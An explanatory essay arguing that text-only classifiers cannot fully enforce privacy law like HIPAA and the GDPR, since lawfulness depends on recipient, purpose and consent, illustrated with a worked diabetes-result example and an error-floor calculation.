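# Can content-based classifiers enforce privacy law that depends on the context of an information flow?

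## What a content classifier sees and what privacy law asks

A content-based classifier is a program that decides from a text alone whether to release it. Organisations run such programs over outgoing email, support transcripts, chatbot replies and application logs, mostly to keep personal data from people who should not have it. Much of privacy law, however, regulates disclosures according to their circumstances. A clinic may be allowed to send a test result to one person but not to another, depending on who receives it, for what purpose and with whose permission. The message often contains none of those facts.

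The example here is the sentence "Maria Lopez's HbA1c was 9.2% on 3 March." HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above, so anyone who understands the number learns that she very probably has diabetes and that her treatment is not controlling it well.

### From text to decision

The program takes in a text x, computes a score s(x) or a label, and compares the score with a threshold τ set by its operator. If s(x) ≥ τ, it holds the text back by redacting parts of it or refusing to send it. Otherwise, it releases the text. Lowering τ means fewer wrongful releases (disclosures that the law forbids and the program lets through) but more over-blocks (disclosures that the law permits or requires and the program stops). Changing τ trades one error for the other without giving the program any information beyond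 x.

The simplest way to compute the score is pattern matching. A pattern for US Social Security numbers matches three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, part of an open-source toolkit, runs a set of recognizers over a text. Some use such patterns, and others use named entity recognition, which picks out the names of people, places and organisations. Each finding has a confidence value, and the operator can set a minimum below which the tool drops findings. The default minimum is zero, so the tool returns every finding unless the operator changes it. Presidio also uses context, which Microsoft defines as "the surrounding text of an entity", to refine its findings. For example, the word "phone" beside ten digits makes a phone number more likely. This definition doesn't cover who will eventually read the text, such as a doctor or a debt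 collector.

Trained detectors learn from labelled examples instead. OpenAI (2026) released one, called Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each of 33 classes for every token. One class is ordinary text. The other 32 combine eight kinds of personal data with four positions a token can have in a passage of such data (start, middle, end or the whole passage). A decoding step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels, and operators can adjust this step to flag more or less text. The eight kinds are personal names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords, but not health information. In the example sentence, the labels fit "Maria Lopez" and perhaps "3 March", but none fits the test result, which is the sensitive part.

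OpenAI tested the filter on a benchmark of synthetic text after correcting errors in the benchmark's annotations. The filter found about 98% of the personal data (a recall of 98.08%), and about 97% of the passages it marked were personal data (a precision of 96.79%). These are high scores for detection, but they don't measure whether anyone was entitled to receive the data, and OpenAI warns against treating the filter as "a legal determination system". It leaves the surrounding system to choose between masking a passage, raising an alert and calling in a reviewer.

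A language model can also classify a text against a policy written in plain English. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes in a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An ordinary trained classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. When the policy is an input, an operator can change it without retraining the model, though OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

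The gain is limited for privacy law. Even if the operator pasted a whole statute into the policy, the model would still have to classify the Lopez sentence without knowing who was about to receive it. Once somebody also supplies the sender, recipient and purpose, the model becomes a context-informed judge rather than a content-based classifier, and its verdict depends on whether those facts are true.

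### What makes a flow appropriate

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, provides terms for the facts that a content classifier is missing. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. An information flow is one transfer of information about a person from a sender to a recipient, and it is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social setting. The goal is not secrecy, so a filter that blocks an appropriate flow can also violate privacy. For example, *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) notes that the theory would count it as a privacy violation if patients were somehow unable to tell their doctors about their health.

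A full norm has five parameters. Three are people in their social roles, namely the sender, the recipient and the subject, who is the person the information is about. The fourth is the information type, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information may pass. Consent is the familiar example, but Nissenbaum also lists confidentiality, legal requirement, reciprocity and sale, and considers the possibilities endless. Benthall and Cummings write a norm as a tuple (s, r, u, a, t), for sender, recipient, subject, attribute and transmission principle. In their example, a patient's (u) medical record (a) may go from the primary care physician (s) to a specialist (r) when the patient requests a referral to that specialist (t). The norm does not cover the transfer if the patient has not made that request.

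The Lopez sentence gives a subject, or at least a name, and an information type, but leaves the other three places in the tuple empty. Nissenbaum insists on all five because a description that omits one is ambiguous, and she cites two large vignette studies she ran with Kirsten Martin in support. She allows shortcuts where the setting fixes a value. In health care, the subject is usually the patient, and a hospital's access-control system deals with a limited range of people and record types. By the same reasoning, a filter that guards a single channel, such as a clinic's mail to employers, has its recipient fixed in advance, but that value comes from the person who installed the filter, not from the text.

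The list of five parameters omits purpose, which is odd for a theory so often applied to law. Nissenbaum instead treats purposes and values as part of what defines a social context. Health care, for example, exists to relieve pain, cure disease and prevent contagion. Lawyers usually mean something narrower, the purpose of a particular disclosure, which could be written into the transmission principle ("for payment only"). The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding use as a sixth parameter because US health and financial privacy rules refer to it so often, and Nissenbaum describes herself as "increasingly persuaded". Wherever it goes in the scheme, an intended use is a fact about the people involved, and the wording of the Lopez sentence is the same whatever they intend.

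### HIPAA and the GDPR in outline

The US law that governs the example is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule binds covered entities, which the health department's summary, *HIPAA Privacy Rule (for Professionals)* (2024), lists as health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and providers that conduct certain transactions electronically. The rule protects individually identifiable health information held by a covered entity, or by a business associate on its behalf, which lawyers call protected health information. Because the definition depends on who holds the information, the Lopez sentence is protected health information in the clinic's files but not in a text message from Maria's sister. Records from which the holder has stripped 18 listed identifiers can fall outside the rule.

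Under §164.502(a), a covered entity may not use or disclose protected health information unless a provision of the rule permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Permitted disclosures include those to the individual, those for treatment, payment or health care operations, and those the individual has authorised in writing. The rule requires disclosure only when individuals exercise their right to see their records or an account of past disclosures, or when the Secretary of Health and Human Services investigates compliance. It also prohibits most health plans from using genetic information for underwriting, and covered entities from selling protected health information without an authorisation stating that they are being paid.

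The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies based on what is done with data instead of who holds it. It covers almost any organisation that processes personal data, and processing includes storage and internal use as well as disclosure. Article 6 requires one of six lawful bases for each instance of processing: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's rights do not outweigh. Health data needs a further justification under Article 9. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5, an organisation must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not later process it in ways incompatible with them. A clinic in Madrid that lawfully holds the Lopez sentence for her care could break the law by reusing it unchanged to advertise glucose monitors.

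### One sentence, five disclosures

Suppose that a US clinic, a covered entity, sends the sentence in five different situations.

| Recipient and circumstances | Result under HIPAA | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Her endocrinologist, for her treatment | Permitted | §164.506(c)(2) |
| Maria Lopez herself | Permitted; required if she exercises her right of access | §164.502(a)(1)(i) and (a)(2)(i) |
| Her health insurer, for payment | Permitted, within the minimum-necessary limit | §164.506(c)(1) and (c)(3); §164.502(b) |
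| Her employer | Forbidden | §164.502(a); §164.508(a)(1) |
| Her employer, with her signed authorization | Permitted, if the authorization is valid and covers the result | §164.502(a)(1)(iv); §164.508 |

The fourth row assumes that no special exception applies, such as the one for workers' compensation. eCFR's *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2026) still listed these sections under the same numbers in June 2026.

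The second row shows that even a cautious filter, one that stops every message with a name and a lab value in it, can put the clinic in breach of a duty to disclose. This happens if the filter blocks Maria Lopez's results after she has asked for them.

The word "employer" doesn't fully describe a recipient. Many US employers sponsor the health plan that insures their staff, and §164.504(f) lets the plan share protected health information with the sponsor for administering the plan, once the plan documents restrict how the sponsor may use or disclose it. The same section bars the plan from disclosing the information for employment-related decisions. So one company, perhaps through one human resources office, may receive health information in one capacity but not in another. The rule thus distinguishes recipients by role rather than name, as Nissenbaum insists.

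The signature in the last row does not guarantee that the disclosure is lawful either. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, an authorization is invalid if it has expired, if it lacks a required element, or if the clinic knows that the patient has revoked it or that a material statement in it is false. The disclosure must also match the authorization's terms, so a form that covers only vaccination records does not allow the clinic to release an HbA1c result.

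### The argument from language models

Doubts about filtering by content for language models go back to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which dealt with training data. Language models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce them later, so companies strip out names, numbers and other sensitive strings beforehand, a practice called data sanitization. This practice rests on the assumption that someone can formally specify what information is private and that an algorithm can then find and remove it. Brown and colleagues argued that neither is true for most natural language, and that sanitization therefore does not preserve privacy.

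In their main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob replies with a question about the custody of her children, and he later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages would not hide the divorce, because Bob's replies also reveal it. Even if the whole conversation were deleted, the divorce would still appear in Bob's exchange with Charlie, in which Alice took no part.

This argument combines two difficulties that have held up differently over time. The first is recognizing private information. Bob's question about custody contains no obviously sensitive string, and people can spell out a Social Security number in phrases such as "the first 2 digits are two two". Brown and colleagues judged that the taggers and chatbots of their time could not make such inferences. Current language models make them easily, so this part of the argument is much weaker than it was.

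The second difficulty is that the text may not contain the relevant facts, in which case, as they put it, no observer, "human or computer", can make the judgment. They give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked documents on shell companies that some 300 journalists discussed in confidence for a year before publishing. On publication day, much of that material stopped being secret, but the words in the journalists' emails did not change, so even a better classifier could not detect the difference from the emails alone.

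Brown and colleagues concede that sanitization is useful for private information that is well defined, static and independent of context. Their proposed remedy, training only on text that people meant for the public, does not help a clinic, which must share private information every day. They argue from cases and do not measure how often the decisive fact is missing.

The concern has since moved from training data to prompts, the text that users type into a chatbot. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that more than three quarters proposed a method meant for any use of a language model. More than half of the papers did not discuss where their method might fail. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were built for general chatbot use rather than a particular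 setting such as medicine. The survey does not establish how often these tools reach the wrong result in law.

Let x be the text and c be everything else about the flow: the roles of the sender and recipient, the purpose, any consent and its current status, and any earlier events that the law takes into account. The legal result is a function of both, L(x, c), while a content-based classifier computes a function of the text alone, f(x). But L combines many conditions, and some of them may depend only on x. The question is which conditions a program can compute from the text and which need other inputs.

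## The parts of privacy law that text can decide

Some legal duties depend almost entirely on the words in a document. For instance, Rule 5.2 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court filing show only the last four digits of a Social Security number or a bank account number. Some filings are exempt and a judge can order otherwise, but a program can usually check compliance from the text of the filing alone.

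HIPAA has a provision of this kind with much larger effects. The law protects health information only while it identifies someone, and §164.514, reproduced in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives a covered entity two ways to establish that it no longer does. The entity can remove a fixed list of identifiers, or it can have an expert assess the risk. After either step the Privacy Rule stops restricting use and disclosure altogether, as HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) confirms. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule.)

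De-identification is the best argument for content-based classifiers. A clinic that sends out the Lopez sentence intact has to know who will receive it and why. If the clinic can de-identify the sentence first, the recipient's role, the purpose and the patient's consent no longer matter legally, and a program that reads and edits text can do most of what compliance requires. But her endocrinologist can't use the result, because he has to know which patient it describes. De-identification therefore suits research data, software logs and training sets for language models, but not care or billing.

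### Eighteen identifiers

Lawyers call the list route the safe harbor. The list covers names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year; ages over 89; telephone and fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; web and IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The clinic must remove these for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It must also remove fragments of them, because HHS treats a data set that contains a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number as outside the safe harbor. A court filing, by contrast, may show those four digits.

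Suppose that Maria Lopez's test result appears in this invented note:

> Ref. K7F2. Maria Lopez, 58, record no. 4471902, 12 Elm Street, Trenton, NJ 08611, tel. 609-555-0142. Former president of the State University. Newark, NJ. HbA1c 9.2% on 3 March 2026. 5/97. Sister, Ana Lopez, also has diabetes. Seen by Dr Chen.

| In the note | Under the safe harbor | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez; record number; telephone number | Remove | The text |
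| 58 | Keep | The text (the age is under 90) |
| 12 Elm Street, Trenton | Remove | The text |
| NJ 08611 | Shorten to NJ 086 | The text and a census table |
| Former president of the State University | Remove | The text and general knowledge |
| Newark, NJ | May stay | Nothing in the note links it to her address |
| HbA1c 9.2% | Keep | The text |
| 3 March 2026 | Shorten to 2026 | The text |
| 5/97 | Shorten to 1997 if a date; keep if a ratio | What the writer meant |
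| Ana Lopez | Remove the name, keep "sister" | The text |
| Dr Chen | May stay | The text, if he is only her doctor |
| Ref. K7F2 | Keep or remove | How the clinic made the code |

A good detector can handle most of these rows. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, which a program can check against stored Census Bureau figures. Some ages have to be calculated. If a record gives 1910 as the year of birth and 2010 as the year of care, the patient was about 100, and HHS says the birth year should be changed to "on or before 1920". A pattern for dates would miss this, but a language model can do the subtraction.

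The remaining rows are harder to decide. HHS gives "5/97" as an example of a string that could be a date or a ratio. It also says that a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" may stay in a new patient's intake notes, because it could refer to an earlier clinic or a car accident as easily as to a home. A clinic may attach a reference code that lets it re-identify the record later, provided that it did not derive the code from information about the patient and does not disclose how to reverse it. The code K7F2 can therefore stay if staff drew it at random but has to go if they computed it from the patient's Social Security number, and the text doesn't show which they did.

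A cautious program can delete all three. HHS says that nobody has to keep a doctor's name in a de-identified record, and the same goes for any other doubtful detail. The record becomes less useful, but the clinic breaks no law. By contrast, when a clinic blocks Maria Lopez's own request for her results, the over-block is itself a breach. A setting where unnecessary deletions are lawful is about the best a detector could have legally, because an operator can set the threshold τ very low and accept many false alarms.

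### What the clinic knows

Deleting the identifiers meets only one of the safe harbor's two requirements. The covered entity must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use what remains, alone or with other information, to identify the patient.

HHS reads this condition narrowly. Actual knowledge means clear and direct knowledge, and a clinic doesn't acquire it merely by reading research on how to re-identify patients. HHS also doesn't expect clinics to presume that every recipient knows how to do so. A clinic making a routine release to a stranger will therefore usually meet the condition with little effort, and whether the data counts as de-identified will depend almost entirely on the list.

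It can fail, though, for reasons that don't appear in the record. In one of HHS's examples, the covered entity knows that the recipient, a researcher on its own staff, has a relative in the data and could recognise them from the details. In another, someone has told the entity that the recipient has a table for identifying the patients. The redacted version of the note above might therefore be de-identified when the clinic sends it to a university in Ohio, but not when it sends it to an employee who is Maria Lopez's nephew and knows that both sisters have diabetes.

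In a third example, a patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the press covered it. A language model with a search engine might find the articles, which would be useful to the clinic. But the legal condition depends on what the covered entity knew, and the program would be answering a slightly different question, whether identification is possible. Once the program reported its findings, the clinic would know about the articles, and the answer to the legal question would change.

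### Very small risk

The second route, expert determination, depends on an assessment of risk rather than a list. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small".

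Part of the analysis is counting the people a record could describe. If N people in the population share the traits visible in the record, a recipient who can list them but can't tell them apart will pick the right one with probability 1/N. HHS describes a data set with a single 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live, so the probability is 1/5. An expert without population figures must assume he is the only one, which makes N = 1, and the expert in HHS's example recommends removing the record.

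Small changes in detail have large effects on N. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. A program with census tables can make this calculation for each record, probably more reliably than a person can.

Besides the count, the risk depends on whether the recipient has a source that links the traits to names. Birth dates appear in public registers. An HbA1c of 9.2% can be distinctive in a small group of patients, but few people outside health care have a list of names and lab values to compare it with, while someone with access to the laboratory's database does. The price of a register can also matter. HHS noted in 2012 that voter lists were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same kind of data could be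 riskier to share in North Carolina. Some experts put an end date on their certifications because the available sources and computing power change.

HHS concludes that a risk finding for a data set in one environment may not apply to the same data set in another. The legal test here depends on both the text and its reader. A detector can supply measurements for the expert's analysis, but someone must specify who the reader is and what that reader can look up.

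HIPAA also has a halfway category, the limited data set, from which the clinic removes 16 kinds of direct identifier but may leave towns, full ZIP codes and exact dates. This is still protected health information, so the clinic may share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only with a recipient who has signed a data use agreement that includes a promise not to identify anyone. A detector can check the text for the 16 identifiers, but it needs the clinic's records to check the purpose and the agreement.

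### How reliable detectors are

A program that removes only most of the identifiers does not satisfy the safe harbor. HHS requires a clinic to remove a listed identifier wherever it occurs in free text, if it is recognizable as one, so recall is more important than precision.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter has a recall of 98.08% on synthetic text, so it would miss about one identifier in 52. If misses were independent, it would catch all ten identifiers in a note about 82% of the time (0.9808¹⁰), and roughly 18 in every 100 such notes would still contain at least one. The true figure could be higher or lower, because real misses tend to cluster in odd names and unusual formats, and hospital notes are messier than a benchmark. A lower threshold would catch more identifiers, but not those for which the filter has no label, such as the former university presidency.

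Indirect clues are harder to detect than names and numbers. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call contextual leakage, in which an answer contains no explicit identifier but combines medical and personal details that could reveal who the patient is. One language model inserted sensitive facts, such as a mental illness or living in a car, into published case reports. Another wrote medical questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. A trained classifier then judged whether each answer revealed any of them.

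Compared with human annotations, this classifier had a recall of 90.7% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 75.3%. These imply a precision of about 64%, so around a third of its alarms were false. The researchers also gave it the list of inserted facts to look for. An ordinary filter would have a harder task, because it would have to work out for itself which details are revealing.

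The benchmark's definition of a leak also differs from the legal one. In its leading example of a leak, the model's answer mentions "your" untreated depression and lack of a refrigerator for injections. If "you" refers to the patient, HIPAA permits the disclosure. Guan and colleagues may well be right that a tactful assistant would leave some of this out, but the text alone doesn't establish a violation.

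Someone may also be able to recover identifiers after they have been removed. Ganesh and colleagues point to attacks in which language models reconstructed or inferred sensitive information from clues left in sanitized text. Microsoft warns Presidio's users that automated detection may miss some sensitive information, and advises them to add other protections.

### Personal data for one holder but not another

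European law has no equivalent of the safe harbor list. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A judgment of September 2025 shows that whether a text meets this definition, and so whether the GDPR applies, can depend on who holds the text. A detector that reads only the text may therefore be unable to decide.

The case followed the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form: codes replaced the commenters' identities, and the SRB kept the means of linking the two. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection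 Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, and the SRB went to court.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) made three points under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. The first was that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the European Data Protection Supervisor did not have to examine the content, purpose or effects of the comments in the case to establish that link. This supports the use of classifiers, because a program can often recognise an opinion from its wording.

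The second point is that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying the authors, the comments may fall outside the definition for that recipient while remaining personal data for the SRB. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. A classifier run on the same file at the SRB and at Deloitte would give the same label in both places, and even a more accurate reading of the comments would not show whether Deloitte could obtain the authors' names.

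The Court's third point was that the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their data, so identifiability had to be assessed at that moment and from the SRB's perspective. Whether Deloitte could identify anyone didn't matter for this duty. A program would therefore need to know which organisation it was working for and which of that organisation's duties it was checking.

The European Commission tried to put a holder-based test into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have changed the definition in Article 4(1) so that data would not necessarily be personal merely because someone could use it to identify a person. EU governments resisted, and a leaked draft from February 2026 dropped the new definition, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital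 package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a September draft that kept the existing general definition but added a rule under which pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on the final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position, so the definition was unchanged and the 2025 judgment still applied to it. The Commission's version would not have made the question easier to answer from text, because a program would still have to know what the holder could find out.

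### Sensitive facts between the lines

An earlier judgment, in case C-184/20 (2022), widened the category of sensitive data. The head of a Lithuanian organisation that received public money had not filed a declaration of private interests, part of which the country's ethics commission would have published online. The declaration asked for the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could infer the filer's sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held that publishing data from which people can indirectly deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data under Article 9.

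A filter that looks for words such as "gay" would find nothing in the declaration. A language model could easily draw the inference, so better classifiers do help here. But the names of almost any couple suggest something about the orientation of both, so a program that followed the judgment literally would have to flag wedding announcements and many emergency contact forms. Other inferences need facts from outside the text. For example, a street address may reveal health information only to someone who knows or finds out that there is an HIV clinic there.

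### What regulators make of output filters

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considered filters on the output of AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the training data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A filter that stops a chatbot from reciting personal data mainly affects the second likelihood, and it offers no protection against someone who runs a copy of the model without the filter.

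In discussing legitimate interests as a lawful basis, the Board's Opinion also gives output filters as an example of a technical measure that can reduce the effect on individuals and so help the organisation justify its processing. The 2025 recommendations from France's regulator, the CNIL, suggest robust filters at the level of the whole system as one way to prevent the processing of personal data. Both regulators treat a filter as a way to lower risk, and neither treats its result for a particular output as a substitute for the legal assessment.

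Content rules can be crude. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored the name.

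Blocking the full name was attractive for someone in Hood's position because it stopped the false story without anyone having to correct the model. But legal rights to accuracy and erasure belong to a particular person, and the filter only matched a name. It blocked true statements as well as false ones, and it did so for every other Brian Hood too, including any who wanted ChatGPT to edit a CV with their name on it.

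## Why the same text can be lawful or unlawful

A content-based classifier must give identical texts the same answer, even when one disclosure is lawful and the other is not. For example, the filter that blocked "David Mayer" treated everyone with that name alike.

In September 2014, staff at a New York clinic for people with HIV faxed a patient's medical records to his employer. He had asked the clinic to mail them to a post office box, according to the National Law Review. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the hospital that ran the clinic describes a second patient, whose records the staff faxed to an office where he volunteered. The hospital paid HHS $387,200 in 2017 to settle the case. Sending the first patient's records to the post office box would have been lawful, but sending them to his employer was not. A classifier reading the records would have found the same diagnoses in either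 case.

### The error floor

Let X and C be the text and context of a randomly chosen flow, and let Y = 1 if the flow is unlawful and Y = 0 if it is lawful. For a text x, let p(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of flows carrying x that are unlawful.

A content-based classifier has to make one decision for x. If it releases x, it is wrong whenever the flow is unlawful, which happens with probability p(x). If it blocks x, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). The better choice therefore still has an error rate of min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). Averaging over all texts, in proportion to how often people send them, gives a bound for every classifier f:

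P(f(X) ≠ Y) ≥ E[min(p(X), 1 − p(X))]

The right-hand side is the error floor, and randomizing the decision doesn't lower it. If the program blocks x with probability q, its error rate on x is q(1 − p(x)) + (1 − q)p(x). This is a weighted average of the two earlier rates, so it can't be lower than the smaller one.

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines it as the lowest error rate that any function from inputs to labels can achieve. The same limit applies to a regular expression, a large language model and a panel of privacy lawyers if they see only the text. It also applies to a model that guesses the recipient from the wording and then applies the law to its guess, because the guess is computed from the same text.

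More information can lower the floor. If the program also receives the recipient's role R, the floor becomes the average of min(p(X, R), 1 − p(X, R)). This can't be higher than before, because the program could ignore R. If the program receives all of C, and every combination of text and context is definitely lawful or definitely unlawful, then every probability is 0 or 1 and the floor is zero.

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, built 500 matched pairs of information flows. Both flows in a pair had the same subject and content but differed in the recipient and the transmission principle, so that one was appropriate and the other was not. Any filter that saw only the shared content would classify both flows the same way and be wrong about one in each pair, an error rate of 50%.

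Wang and colleagues gave four small language models the full scenarios and examined the models' internal activations. In the deeper layers, a simple statistical measure ranked an appropriate flow above an inappropriate one more than 90% of the time. So even small models can distinguish the two when told who is receiving the information and on what condition. However, the pairs came from templates designed to produce this contrast, and in real correspondence far fewer than half of messages are unlawful.

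### Choosing between errors

An operator may not care equally about both kinds of error. Let a be the cost of an over-block and b the cost of a wrongful release. Blocking x has an average cost of a(1 − p(x)), because it does harm only when the flow was lawful. Releasing x has an average cost of b·p(x). Blocking is therefore cheaper when b·p(x) > a(1 − p(x)), which rearranges to

p(x) > a / (a + b)

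If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should block texts that are more likely unlawful than lawful. If a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%, and the operator should block many texts that are almost certainly lawful. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that reasonably refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also points out that the harms needn't be measured in money. Only their ratio affects the decision, so a clinic doesn't have to put a price on either one.

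The lowest average loss any classifier can reach is E[min(a(1 − p(X)), b·p(X))]. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives an equivalent formula in which the two penalties, a and b, add up to 1 and can differ between groups. A clinic could use this to treat wrongly releasing an HIV result as worse than wrongly releasing a flu vaccination record. That would change the threshold for each kind of record, but it would not help the clinic identify which HIV results are going to the wrong person.

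In a hypothetical case, a clinic's filter handles 1,000 messages that all repeat the Lopez sentence, of which 970 are lawful and 30 are unlawful. In practice, these would be results for many patients in a fixed template, with names and numbers that give no hint of the recipient. For this text p(x) = 0.03, so the error floor is 3%. The filter reaches that floor by releasing every message, which makes it 97% accurate but stops none of the unlawful disclosures.

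Suppose wrongly releasing a message does 50 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, so b = 50a. Blocking everything then does 970a of harm and releasing everything does 30 × 50a = 1,500a, so the filter should block everything, as the 2% threshold implies. Blocking a random half of the messages does 1,235a of harm on average, halfway between the two, and is never the best choice when they differ. If b were only 20a, releasing everything would do 600a of harm and would be the better choice. The switch comes at b = 970a/30, or about 32a. The values of a and b determine whether the filter fails the 970 people who should have received a message or the 30 patients whose information went to the wrong place, but they can't help it tell the two groups apart.

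### Adding the recipient's role

Suppose the clinic now tells the program what kind of recipient each message has. The 1,000 messages break down as follows, still with b = 50a.

| Recipient | Lawful | Unlawful | Cheaper decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 597 | 3 | Release | 150a |
| Patient | 200 | 0 | Release | 0 |
| Health insurer | 169 | 1 | Release | 50a |
| Employer | 4 | 26 | Block | 4a |
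| Total | 970 | 30 | | 204a |

The program now makes eight errors instead of 30, so the error floor falls from 3% to 0.8%. The loss falls from 970a to 204a. The program stops 26 of the 30 unlawful disclosures and holds back only four lawful messages. The improvement comes from one additional fact about each flow, not from better analysis of the text.

Correcting the remaining errors requires other facts. The four employers had signed authorizations from the patients, so access to the consent records would remove those over-blocks. Three messages went to doctors who weren't treating the patient, and one went to an insurer that no longer covered her. Correcting these four errors requires knowing the recipient's relationship to the patient, as well as whether the recipient is a doctor or an insurer. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) tests a similar problem with a recipient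 who routinely handles bank details in a payroll job but is taking part in a shared activity about climate data. The payroll job doesn't give anyone a reason to share bank details in that activity.

### When blocking breaks the law

The disclosures that HIPAA requires can make blocking the worse choice when a program is unsure, although engineers often treat it as the safe option. Suppose that, in the invented case, 40 of the 200 messages to patients answer formal access requests, and that the clinic considers a failure to answer one as bad as a wrongful release. Using the text alone, the clinic can fulfil its duty to those 40 patients only by exposing 30 others. Blocking everything now produces a loss of 930a for the ordinary lawful messages and 40 × 50a = 2,000a for the required ones, or 2,930a in total. Releasing everything still produces a loss of 1,500a, so it becomes the better policy,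 even though the text and the share of unlawful flows are unchanged.

A filter that receives only the text can't make an exception for the 40, because their messages look like all the rest. If it also receives the recipient's role, it can make the exception by releasing everything addressed to patients.

### Clues in the text

The best objection to this argument is that real messages are rarely identical. A referral letter might begin "Dear Dr Chen, thank you for seeing Ms Lopez", list her medicines and end with her family doctor's signature. A capable language model can infer the sender, recipient and purpose from these details, and can often tell a referral from a letter to an employer. The proof shows that a floor exists, but not that it is high. If p(x) is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every text, the floor is close to zero and hardly matters in practice.

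This is correct, and it may well describe some channels. Ushio and colleagues note that the classes in real-world data sets are often well separated, and cite an image-recognition test on which a model's error rate was 0.05%. Better models can also use subtler clues, such as the tone of a letter or a reference to an earlier appointment, so their error rates may fall a long way before they reach the floor.

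A low floor can be misleading, though. The floor can't exceed the share of flows that are unlawful, because releasing everything already achieves that error rate. In a clinic where 3% of messages are unlawful, the floor is at most 3% even if the text contains no clues about which ones they are. The operator needs to know how many of those unlawful messages the filter can catch and how many lawful ones it would stop in the process.

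Measuring the floor is also difficult. Ushio and colleagues estimate it by averaging min(p, 1 − p) over a sample of inputs. They don't know the true p, but they can approximate it by averaging several independent labels for each input. In privacy law, the equivalent would be to collect many flows with the same or nearly the same text and establish whether each one was lawful.

With too few labels per text, the estimated floor is too low. With only one, the estimated p is always 0 or 1, so the estimated floor is always zero, even for the 1,000 identical messages. An ordinary test set, in which each message appears once with one verdict, therefore can't be used to estimate the floor this way.

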